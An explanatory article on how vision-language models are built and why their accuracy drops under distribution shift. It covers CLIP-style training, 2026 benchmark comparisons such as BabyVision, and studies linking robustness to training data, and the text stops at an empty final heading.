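# Why multimodal AI systems excel at familiar tasks and fail under distribution shift

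## How multimodal models work and how their inputs can shift

Multimodal AI systems are models that take images, video or sound together with text. They describe photographs, read charts, answer questions about X-rays and steer robot arms. Such a system can match an expert at one task and then fail a close variant that people find easy. In *Shift Happens*, the abstract of a session at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ni and Goyal describe models that do well on curated benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) but often fail unpredictably in real use, where the inputs change. Researchers call this kind of change a distribution shift, meaning a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

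### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose someone photographs a kitchen table and asks, "How many mugs are on the table?" The usual tool for this is a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that receives image data along with text and writes an answer. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides VLMs into an image encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. Liu, Li and colleagues built a simple and widely copied example, LLaVA-1.5, in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023).

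The software scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. This gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each with 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The image encoder, the network that turns pixels into vectors, multiplies each patch's values by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, and adds a signal for the patch's position. Further layers then mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch showing only a white curve can reflect the rim and handle around it. The encoder's 576 output vectors are the visual tokens.

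Next comes the connector, in LLaVA-1.5 a small two-layer network. It converts each visual token into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The question, cut into word pieces, goes into the same row of vectors, and the language model processes the whole row together. It then writes the answer one piece at a time, each piece depending on the visual tokens, the question and whatever it has written so far:

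P(answer | image, question) = ∏ P(yₗ | visual tokens, question, y₁ … yₗ₋₁)

where yₗ is the l-th piece of the answer. The encoder has finished before the question enters, so in this design the 576 tokens are the same whatever anyone asks.

Shrinking an image before encoding it removes some detail. A phone picture 4,032 pixels wide shrinks by a factor of twelve, so a label 96 pixels wide ends up 8 pixels wide, smaller than a single patch. Liu and colleagues tried to keep more detail by cutting a larger image into tiles, encoding each tile separately, and adding a shrunken copy of the whole image so that the language model also gets the overall scene. This method produces more tokens. *Script* (2025), a paper on discarding surplus visual tokens, reports 2,880 tokens for a 672-by-672-pixel image, five times the original 576.

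LLaVA-1.5 was trained in two stages. The first used 558,000 image-text pairs to align the visual tokens with the language model's word vectors. The second used 665,000 examples of instructions and answers about images to teach the model to do what a user asks. Both datasets are small because the encoder and the language model had already received most of their training.

### Contrastive training

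The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 comes from OpenAI's CLIP model. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text. Each encoder produces an embedding, a single vector that represents the whole image or text.

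Training proceeds in batches of N image-text pairs. Within a batch, the procedure compares every image with every text, which makes a table of N × N similarities. The N entries on the diagonal belong to real pairs; the other N² − N are mismatches. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of real pairs together and pushes the others apart. For image i, the quantity to minimise is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

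where sᵢⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of image i and text j, and τ is a learned number that sets how sharply the formula penalises near misses. A matching term does the same for each text against all the images, and the loss averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held more than a billion mismatches.

CLIP-style models score how well an image and a text match. They can sort pictures into categories without any labelled examples of those categories. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement gives the example of telling dogs from cats by checking whether a picture fits "a photo of a dog" better than "a photo of a cat". A VLM such as LLaVA-1.5 drops the text encoder, keeps the image encoder and uses the vectors of the individual patches instead of the single embedding. The original training to match images with captions still affects what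 those vectors contain. For example, whether they record the number of mugs in a picture depends a good deal on whether that number ever helped the model pick the right caption out of 32,768 during training.

### From answers to movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents an open VLA with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. Its front half consists of the familiar image encoder, connector and language model. The encoder combines a CLIP-style network with DINOv2, whose features help with spatial reasoning.

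OpenVLA takes one camera image and an instruction, such as "put eggplant into pot" in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), and outputs seven numbers that specify the next movement of the robot's hand. But a language model outputs word pieces and has no native way to output a continuous number. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study with a real robot arm, describes a workaround that divides the range of each of the seven numbers into 256 bins, each covering about 0.4% of the range, and reassigns the 256 least-used vocabulary entries to stand for the bins. Many recent VLAs don't use bins. In the flow-based designs that *ActionCache* (2026) describes, a separate module starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of continuous movements.

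A VLA also works in a loop, because each movement changes what the camera shows next. One early mistake can therefore lead the robot to a scene that none of its training demonstrations contained.

### Three ways the data can change

Write X for the image, Q for the question and Y for the right answer. The data that a model learns from follow some joint distribution over all three, and the chain rule of probability splits it up:

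P(X, Q, Y) = P(X) · P(Q | X) · P(Y | X, Q)

P(X) is how often each kind of image turns up. P(Q | X) is how often people ask each question about a given image. P(Y | X, Q) is the rule a model has to learn, which links an image and a question to the answer. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes the typical question-answering model as an approximation of this rule. Any of the three factors can change while the other two stay the same.

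New kinds of images change P(X), the distribution of inputs. For example, an app that learned to read road signs from daytime pictures might be used at dusk in the rain. The images have changed, but the signs' meanings and the driver's question have not. OpenAI reported a clear case with CLIP, which reads text in pictures fairly well but identified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI attributed this to images that the training data had not covered.

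A question shift occurs when familiar images come with new questions, which changes P(Q | X). For example, a supermarket might train a system on shelf photographs with the question "Which product is this?" and, a year later, use the same kind of photograph to ask how many packets are left. Even smaller changes in the question have caused real systems to fail. According to Liu and colleagues, the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions because its training data lacked them. They also show that InstructBLIP, a rival model trained on many one-word answers, responded to "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail" with only "yes".

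A changed rule is a change in P(Y | X, Q) itself. Someone photographs a milk carton and asks which recycling bin it belongs in, then moves to a town that sorts its rubbish differently. Same carton, same question, different bin. Better vision is no help here, because the answer was never in the picture, and a person would get it wrong too until a neighbour explained. (If the user types the new town's rules into the question, the case becomes a question shift, and the model at least has a chance.)

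When only the images or the questions change, the rule stays put. A model that had learned the rule for every possible image and question would lose nothing. To see where the loss comes from, let e(x, q) be a model's error rate on question q about image x. Its average error in use is

Σ P′(x) · P′(q | x) · e(x, q)

with primes for the distributions in use. Training pushes e(x, q) down for the combinations that the training data contain in quantity. For combinations that were rare or absent it may be low as well, if what the model learned happens to carry over, but nothing in the training forced it to be. A shift moves weight onto such combinations. An accuracy figure therefore describes a model together with a distribution, and can change a great deal when the model stays exactly the same.

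*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced VQA-CP, a well-known test that reshuffles a set of questions so that the most common answer to "what sport" questions is tennis in the training data and baseball in the test data. This changes which pictures come with the question, so P(Y | Q) shifts. A picture of a tennis match still shows tennis, so P(Y | X, Q) stays the same and the rule hasn't changed, though the shift is easy to misclassify. A model does worse on the test data if it relies on the language prior, the answer that the text alone makes likely.

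Researchers can separate image shifts from question shifts by changing one input at a time. *Domain-robust VQA with diverse datasets and methods but no target labels* (2021) changed the visual style of photographs or paraphrased the questions, while keeping the answers fixed. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh et al., 2025) tested LLaVA models on 61 combinations of familiar and shifted data, including unusual images and questions in languages such as Korean, Hindi and Greek. Answer quality fell as the shift grew, and fell most when images and text shifted together. GPT-4 graded the answers in the pilot experiments, so the size of the drops depends partly on which kinds of answers it rates highly.

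In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) trained PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model from Google, on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. They then ran it on other question sets without further training and scored its answers against human ones.

| What differs from the training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (held-out VQAv2 questions) | 86.3 |
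| Images edited to remove an object irrelevant to the question | 94.4 |
| Images edited to remove a relevant object, so that the answer changes | 69.4 |
| Questions reworded | 78.9 |
| Questions that people wrote to defeat a model | 49.8 |
| Photographs and questions from visually impaired users | 22.9 |

A shift cannot by itself make a task easier, so the edited images in the 94.4 row must have been paired with easier questions. Differences in difficulty presumably affect the other rows too.

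### What counts as brittleness

Brittleness is a large loss of accuracy after a change that leaves the task just as solvable for people. Showing it requires scores from before and after the change, and a check that people can still do the task. The reworded questions come closest to meeting these conditions because a paraphrase keeps the meaning. PaliGemma lost about seven points on them, which is a mild case. The 22.9 figure is much more dramatic but much harder to interpret, because people who cannot see the viewfinder often take poor pictures, and a sighted person might also struggle with some of them.

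A model can be weak at a task without being brittle. OpenAI found that CLIP, used without extra training, counted objects only slightly better than random guessing. A model that counts that badly on every kind of picture is weak at counting but not brittle, because it has little accuracy to lose. The distinction matters to anyone who relies on test scores, because a weak model does badly on the ordinary test while a brittle one passes it. OpenAI compares models tuned to a benchmark with a student who prepared for an exam by studying only past years' questions. To account for differences in ordinary skill, researchers also calculate effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its score on the reference data would predict.

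Inputs designed by an attacker also need separate treatment, because they test the worst case of a shift and are weak evidence about the usual case. An attacker can try thousands of alterations, many too slight for a person to notice, and keep the one that makes the model fail. In the notation above, the attacker searches for the largest e(x, q) within a limit on how much the input may change, whereas dusk and rain produce an average over whatever happens to be on the road. Questions written to defeat a model fall between these cases, because people looked for failures but used ordinary language and could not alter the pixels. PaliGemma's 49.8% on these questions is evidence that such failures exist, but it is a poor guide to how often users would encounter one. Shifts can also be severe without an attacker, since the model did worst on the questions from visually impaired users, who wanted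 correct answers.

The strongest models of 2026 still fail many counting questions that people answer correctly. In a comparison across 34 visual capabilities, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 82.7 for visual counting, against 94.0 for people. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on everyday visual questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold, and included only questions that three people had each independently answered correctly. Given three attempts at each question, GPT-6 Astra got 27.5% of the counting questions right at least once, and none of the seven other models did better. The benchmark excludes questions that current models reliably solve, so this result greatly overstates how often the model would miscount an ordinary photograph.

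## What the strongest models could and could not see in 2026

GPT-6 Astra's performance varies widely across the 34 visual capabilities that Rasheed and colleagues measured. It reads text in pictures as accurately as people do, but on microscope images of tissue it gets less than a third of the human score. Counting, where it also fell short of people, is somewhere between its best and worst capabilities.

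### A profile of six systems

The September 2026 study tested six general-purpose systems: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The researchers, most of them at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), gave every system the same instructions and images from 55 benchmarks, and used the strongest reasoning setting that suited the task. They favoured benchmarks where current systems could still improve, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary pictures. For comparison, they collected human scores where available, and results from specialist models or earlier general-purpose ones.

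| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other five | Reference model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 97.5 | – | 98.0 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 91.7 | – | 89.3 |
| 2D spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 89.1 | – | 95.8 |
| Object detection | 89.1 | 87.0 | 78.4 | – |
| Depth (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.44 | – |
| Image restoration (decibels) | 17.7 | 17.5 | 30.7 | – |
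| Grounding in remote-sensing images | 26.4 | 20.2 | 75.5 | – |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 23.1 | 57.1 | 82.0 |

The rows use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row. The systems are most consistently strong at reading. All six beat the human score on documents and charts, and even the weakest scores 93.8 on reading text. Scores vary more on spatial reasoning in flat images, where GPT-6 Astra matches people at 96.0 and Claude Fable 5 gets 79.3.

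Estimating depth means working out how far each visible point is from the camera. The usual error measure is the average of |d̂ − d| / d, where d is the true distance and d̂ is the estimate. GPT-6 Astra's error is about 1.4 times that of Depth Anything 3, a specialist model, and in 3D scene reconstruction its error is 2.3 times the specialist's. These figures depend on how well a model can report depth as well as how well it perceives it. Writing out a distance for every pixel is awkward for a language model, so Rasheed and colleagues assembled many of the depth maps from surfaces and anchor points that the models predicted, or ran code that the models wrote. This step may have lost some detail.

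Image restoration means recovering a clean photograph from a dark, blurred or noisy one. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

where M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared difference from the original. Because the scale is logarithmic, the 13-decibel gap between GPT-6 Astra and the specialist means roughly twenty times the squared error. In one example GPT-6 Astra directed a separate image model to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley. The result looked convincing, but four pins had become five, and the lettering on a banner had changed. Someone tidying up holiday pictures might not mind. A radiologist would.

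Remote-sensing grounding requires a model to outline an object in an overhead image from a description of it. The score is the area where the model's outline and the correct one overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. GPT-6 Astra averages 26.4%, while RSRefSeg 2, a dedicated model, averages 75.5%.

The pathology benchmark uses microscope images of melanoma, a skin cancer. A model has to find the cell nuclei and name the type of each. For each type, the benchmark computes F₁ = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision, the share of the model's labels that are right, and R is recall, the share of the real nuclei that it found. It averages F₁ over the types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. All six systems scored between 14.1 and 23.8. Rasheed and colleagues noticed that the models could often locate a nucleus accurately and still get its type wrong, particularly for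 subtle or uncommon types. The low scores therefore don't come only from poor outlines, and success at locating nuclei carries over poorly to identifying their types.

Some other scores are remarkably high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claims that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. A hospital choosing pathology software could learn very little from either claim.

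Some of the comparisons favor the new systems more than they appear to, because several "reference models" are earlier generalists instead of specialists. The reference for reasoning about remote-sensing images is GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, so GPT-6 Astra's lead of 46.3 to 43.9 doesn't show how it compares with dedicated software. In finding a described object in a 3D scene, GPT-6 Astra scores 73.8 against 46.5 for the reference, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but people score 95.0. The human scores also depend on who took each benchmark. People score 82.0 on pathology but only 45.5 on the medical questions, where GPT-6 Astra scores 86.0. It would be rash to conclude that the model understands medical images better than doctors do without knowing who those people were.

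The profile lists strengths and weaknesses at one moment, so a low score in it is evidence of weakness but not, alone, of brittleness.

### BabyVision through the year

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) gives some idea of how fast such weaknesses disappear. The test aims to measure vision with as little help from language and knowledge as possible. The team consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, chose about 100 sample images and searched the web for similar ones. Annotators wrote questions and worked solutions for the best of some 4,000 candidates, and two experts independently checked that each answer followed from the picture.

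The finished test has 388 questions of 22 types. One type shows tangled lines and asks where each leads. Others ask which piece fills a hole, which shadow belongs to an object, or how many blocks are in a stack when some are hidden behind others. About two thirds of the questions require a written answer, which makes lucky guesses less likely than on a multiple-choice test.

Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, took the full test and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Eighty children from a single school, twenty each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, took a 20-question version in one class period. Most of the models did worse on it than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. That gap is only about four questions,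 so the exact ranking by age is much less reliable than the comparison with adults on the full test.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to the way the models turn shapes into words. In one puzzle, three winding lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three bins. Gemini 3 Pro Preview described each route in words (left, down, along the bottom) and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. A person follows a curve through a crossing almost without noticing it, whereas a model describing the route in words has to pick a branch at each crossing. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the models' written reasoning, which may not show where the information was lost.

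Much higher scores followed. In June, LLM Stats' *BabyVision* page, a public leaderboard, listed a developer-reported 68.5% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Later in the year, Moonshot's *Kimi K3* model card reported 85.7% for K3, 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.5% for Claude Fable 5. By those numbers, the best model's gap to adults had shrunk from 44 points to less than four.

The models in Moonshot's comparison could write and run Python code while they worked, whereas the January models had only a prompt. Code can enlarge part of a picture, measure a distance or compare two regions pixel by pixel. In *ResVision*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3 on BabyVision themselves in November, with and without help.

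| Source | Model | Help | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | None | 49.7 |
| LLM Stats | Kimi K2.6 | Not stated | 68.5 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Python | 85.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5 | Python | 90.5 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Kimi K3 | None | 55.1 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Kimi K3 | Image resized first | 74.1 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Kimi K3 | Image resized, plus zooming | 80.8 |
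| Chen and colleagues | Adults | None | 94.1 |

Without help, Kimi K3 scored only about five points higher than January's leader. Most of the apparent progress from 49.7% to 85.7% depended on the help the model received. The two laboratories used different settings, but these probably don't explain a gap of 30 points, because Kimi K3's score moved by only about three points when Zhan and colleagues varied the randomness of its answers in their best setup. Kimi K3 is only one model, though, and it comes from a different company than the January leader. Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra might do much better unaided.

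The effect of resizing is the most informative result in the table. Before the model saw a picture, software estimated how much fine detail it held and rescaled it accordingly, which spread small details over more visual tokens. Resizing adds no information to a picture, yet it raised Kimi K3's score by 19 points and those of three other models by between 15 and 24. At least some of the information was evidently in the original image but didn't reach the language model in a usable form. This suggests that words are only part of the problem, though it doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' explanation, since a model could lose some detail in the encoder and more in the wording.

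Chen and colleagues released the test publicly and collected 1,400 extra training examples by the same procedure, both of which could also have raised later scores. Training on puzzles of this kind makes the test more familiar to a model, so a higher score is weaker evidence of how the model handles other kinds. Five of the test's authors also work at Moonshot, and NVIDIA, which offers Kimi K3 through its own service, labels the 85.7% "partner-reported". These are reasons to give weight to the November runs, whose authors had no model of their own in the comparison, but they are not evidence that any developer trained on the test questions.

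### Whether the gaps are lasting

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of current AI, regards these systems' visual understanding as an illusion. He was responding to a Stanford paper in which models described images that nobody had given them. He concludes that jobs that depend on visual understanding, such as architect, cartographer or film editor, are probably safe "until entirely new techniques are developed". If he is right, new versions of the same kind of model should keep failing at tasks that require visual understanding.

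In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that skill at one task doesn't predict skill at related ones in AI as it often does in people. "Jagged intelligence" means that a system excels at some problems but fails at others that seem similar. Her examples are mostly verbal. In one, a word problem about picking kiwis mentions that five of them were rather small, which doesn't affect the total. Irrelevant details like this caused several models to do much worse. She writes that such failures have persisted as the systems have progressed, and quotes OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If she is right, a high score on one task will remain a poor guide to performance on another, even if average scores rise.

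The opposing view is that the gaps are temporary. If a model fails at a task because developers haven't yet worked on it or made the model large enough, a published weakness should disappear within a few releases. Newer models should also be closer to the reference on nearly every task, including those on which all current models do badly.

Rasheed and colleagues evaluated six systems released at different times, so their results allow a rough test. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The last column below shows the improvement from Gemini to GPT-6 Astra as a fraction of the gap between Gemini and the best reference, human or machine.

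| Capability | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | GPT-6 Astra (September) | Best reference | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video segmentation | 34.9 | 84.5 | 91.0 | 88% |
| 3D and multi-view reasoning | 66.8 | 89.6 | 94.1 | 84% |
| Visual logic | 60.5 | 81.1 | 87.0 | 78% |
| Depth (error) | 1.19 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 75% |
| Counting | 78.5 | 82.7 | 94.0 | 27% |
| Remote-sensing grounding | 11.2 | 26.4 | 75.5 | 24% |
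| Microscopy and pathology | 14.1 | 23.8 | 82.0 | 14% |
| Image restoration | 17.5 | 17.7 | 30.7 | 2% |

Comparing two models from two companies gives only a crude timeline, and some of these differences surely reflect the companies' priorities. Even so, the results in the top half of the table are hard to reconcile with a general inability to see. Video segmentation requires outlining objects and following them from frame to frame, which no model can do from the wording of a question alone. (The remaining gap to the specialist is 7.9 points in the study's text but 6.5 in its results table.) Progress also didn't require a wholly new design. Moonshot AI lists an image encoder with 401 million parameters among Kimi K3's components, so the model still combines an encoder with a language model. Marcus could fairly reply that a model that needs Python to solve a children's puzzle hasn't learned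 to see it. That is a reasonable objection to the BabyVision scores, but it matters less to a user whose practical concern is whether the system gets the answer right.

The bottom half of the table gives reason to doubt that every gap will close within months. Restoration scores barely moved, and the five systems that have one (Claude Fable 5 does not) are within half a decibel of each other. On pathology, all the systems score far below both people and the specialist. When systems from six companies fail on the same task, a shared cause is more likely than an oversight at one company. Rasheed and colleagues find that the remaining gaps cluster where a task needs exact measurements, faithful reconstruction, consistency over time or rare expert knowledge. This describes the pattern but doesn't explain it, and each kind of gap could have a different cause. A single snapshot also can't rule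 out that pathology will make the same gains as video segmentation a year later.

Release dates are a poor guide to performance. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which also came out in September, scored 33.8 on video segmentation, slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it was the best of the six models at answering questions about videos, with 75.6. The order is reversed on remote-sensing reasoning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 50.0 and GPT-6 Astra scores 46.3.

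Mitchell's account would lead us to expect these reversals, and there are sharper ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.0 at finding an object from a description and 31.1 at detecting objects. The measures and images differ between the two, but Qwen 3.8-Max scored 87.7 and 87.0 on the same capabilities, so the detection test wasn't simply too hard. In January, Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 83.3% on one kind of BabyVision line puzzle and 13.2% on another, where adults got 100% and 89.5%. With 388 questions divided among 22 types, each type has only about 18, so a few lucky answers can shift a score noticeably, but not by 70 points.

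Outside help, such as resizing and zooming, also improves results unevenly. It raised Kimi K3's score by more than 25 points on BabyVision but by only seven on ZeroBench, a set of visual questions designed to be too hard for the models of early 2025, where Zhan and colleagues still measured just 20.3%. With the same help, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a smaller relative of Qwen 3.8-Max, gained 31 points on BabyVision but lost four on CountQA, a counting test. Moonshot AI reports ZeroBench results between 34% and 46% for five models with tools, even when a question counts as solved if any of five attempts is correct. Scores also stayed low on WorldVQA, which tests whether models can name what they see.

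Newer models than GPT-6 Astra were already in use by November. *ManipScope* (2026), a test of robot manipulation, includes GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The older model moved a cup onto a pad in four of five attempts, while the newer model succeeded once. The older model put a seal on a coaster in four of five attempts, and the newer model did so in all five. Five attempts per task are far too few to establish that the newer model got worse at anything, but the results are a reason to repeat a test after an upgrade.

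The remaining gaps fit Marcus's list of jobs better than they fit his diagnosis. Cartographers and civil engineers need outlines and distances that are accurate to within a small error, and general-purpose systems are still poor at this. But this work may not require entirely new techniques. Dedicated models already outline objects in remote-sensing images almost three times as accurately as GPT-6 Astra, and a general-purpose system can use one as a tool. Pathology is harder to fix this way because the specialist model that Rasheed and colleagues used as their reference scores 25 points below people.

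## How performance depends on the training data

A person who recognises a mug in a photograph will usually recognise it in a sketch too. A model is much more likely to do the same if its training data contained sketches. Companies seldom publish the training data for their strongest models, so most of the evidence comes from smaller models that researchers can retrain with parts of the data removed.

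### Separating robustness from accuracy

If a new model does better on sketches than an old one, it may have become better at handling sketches, or it may just be better at recognising objects of any kind. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and on many sets of shifted images. Ordinary classifiers fell close to a single line, so a model's ImageNet accuracy predicted its accuracy on the shifted images quite well. Effective robustness is what remains after subtracting that prediction:

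effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on reference data)

where β is the trend fitted to ordinary models. The trend is close to a straight line only on a stretched scale, such as the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the accuracy.

Suppose that blur halves the odds that an ordinary model answers correctly. A model with 80% accuracy on sharp photographs has odds of 4 to 1, so on blurred ones its odds should be 2 to 1, which is 66.7% accuracy. For a model with 90% accuracy on sharp photographs, the odds should fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, which is 81.8% accuracy.

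| Model | Sharp photographs (%) | Blurred photographs (%) | Predicted for blurred (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 |
| B | 90.0 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 0 |
| C | 80.0 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 8.3 |

Model B is the best choice for labeling blurred photographs because it gets the most right. Model C is more interesting to researchers because it is more accurate on blurred photographs than its accuracy on ordinary ones predicts, and whatever caused this might also improve model B.

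Taori and colleagues found that most techniques for making classifiers robust added little or no effective robustness on naturally shifted images. Training against artificial changes, such as added noise, rarely helped with natural ones. Larger and more varied training sets sometimes helped. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar trends well beyond ImageNet, including in satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. They also found exceptions, such as tissue slides from different hospitals, where accuracy on the reference data did not reliably predict accuracy on the shifted data. Effective robustness is measured against that predicted accuracy, so it is not very informative when the prediction is poor.

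### How CLIP left the trend

Radford and colleagues found in 2021 that CLIP performed far above the trend. They compared CLIP, with no extra training, to ResNet-101, an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet, because both models had the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test images | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| New photographs, gathered in the same way | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
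| Sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| Photographs chosen because classifiers failed on them | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

Because CLIP and ResNet-101 score equally on the reference test, the last column is roughly CLIP's effective robustness, assuming that ResNet-101 lies near the trend. The bottom row overstates CLIP's advantage because its test, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same design, so it was almost bound to do badly on them. The sketches and paintings are better evidence because nobody chose them to make a particular model fail.

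In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five differences from earlier classifiers that could explain CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its content, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and contrastive training itself. They recovered the original Flickr text for more than 460,000 ImageNet photographs and trained CLIP-style models on the pairs. Despite the captions and contrastive training, these models were no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers of the same accuracy. The researchers also trained models without captions on a much more varied collection of Flickr images, and these were about as robust as CLIP-style models trained on the same images with captions. They concluded that the varied content of the training data explained most of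 CLIP's robustness and that the other four factors added little or nothing.

Radford and colleagues had already found that using ImageNet's labels to fit a new classifier to CLIP's image features raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 85.4%, but slightly lowered average accuracy on the shifted sets. On the ordinary trend, a nine-point gain on ImageNet should have come with a gain on the shifted sets too, so the model's effective robustness fell. The model learned something specific to ImageNet from the extra training.

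CLIP is hard to compare with ImageNet classifiers because a test that is a distribution shift for them may not be one for CLIP. Sketches are a shift for ResNet-101, which was trained on ImageNet, but CLIP's training images came from the web and presumably included many sketches. High effective robustness could therefore mean that CLIP generalizes well, or that it was trained on images like those in the test.

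### Removing the familiar images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2024) tested the second explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* For each test image, they measured how similar the closest ImageNet training image was, then removed every more similar image from LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions from the web. They trained a CLIP-style model on the rest, so it had no closer match to any test image than an ImageNet classifier has. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, which showed that near-copies of the test images were not the main source of CLIP's robustness. The researchers also found that training on a particular quarter of LAION, about 100 million images, was enough to match the robustness of a model trained on the whole collection.

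The first experiment still left many sketches in the training data. Removing a sketch that closely resembles a test image of a violin leaves other sketches of violins and thousands of dogs and chairs, from which a model can learn how lines on white paper represent solid objects. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed whole visual styles for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025). One training set contained only natural photographs, and another only renditions such as drawings and paintings. The models kept much less of their robustness than in the first experiment. CLIP-style models trained only on photographs did considerably worse on renditions than models trained on both, and a significant part of CLIP's usual performance depended on training images in the same style as the test images.

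The two results are compatible if CLIP generalizes well within a style it has seen but poorly to a new one. Someone who plans to use such a model on line drawings would need drawings in the training data, though probably not of every object. The second study's conclusion, that training on web data creates an illusion of generalization, seems too strong to me as a description of both experiments together, since recognizing a drawn violin after seeing mostly drawn dogs is still a kind of generalization. But it is a fair warning about the table above, where CLIP's lead on sketches and renditions is weak evidence of how it would do on a style absent from the web.

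### How often a model has seen a concept

Individual concepts vary in familiarity too. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in five training sets. They counted an example only if the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, including CLIP-style models and image generators. Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count:

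accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of training examples)

Every tenfold increase in examples therefore adds the same number of points, b. Suppose b is 15 and a model with 100 pictures of some beetle in its training data recognises it 30% of the time.

| Pictures of the beetle | Accuracy (%) | Extra pictures needed for the last 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | – |
| 1,000 | 45 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 9,000 |
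| 100,000 | 75 | 90,000 |

Doubling the whole training set would add about 4.5 points (15 × log₁₀ 2) to accuracy on both the beetle and common insects, so the beetle would stay just as far behind until accuracy on common insects levelled off near 100%. On these numbers, a museum would gain far more from 900 well-chosen pictures of the beetle than from a model trained on twice as much of the web.

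Udandarao and colleagues found that models still did better on concepts that appeared more often in the training data after accounting for training images that closely resembled the test images. The same relation appeared in artificial data. The evidence is still mostly correlational, and rare things can be hard to recognise for other reasons, as with beetle species that look alike. The study also counted concepts rather than questions about them, so a model trained on thousands of captions that mention mugs may still be unable to count mugs.

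### Rare names in 2026

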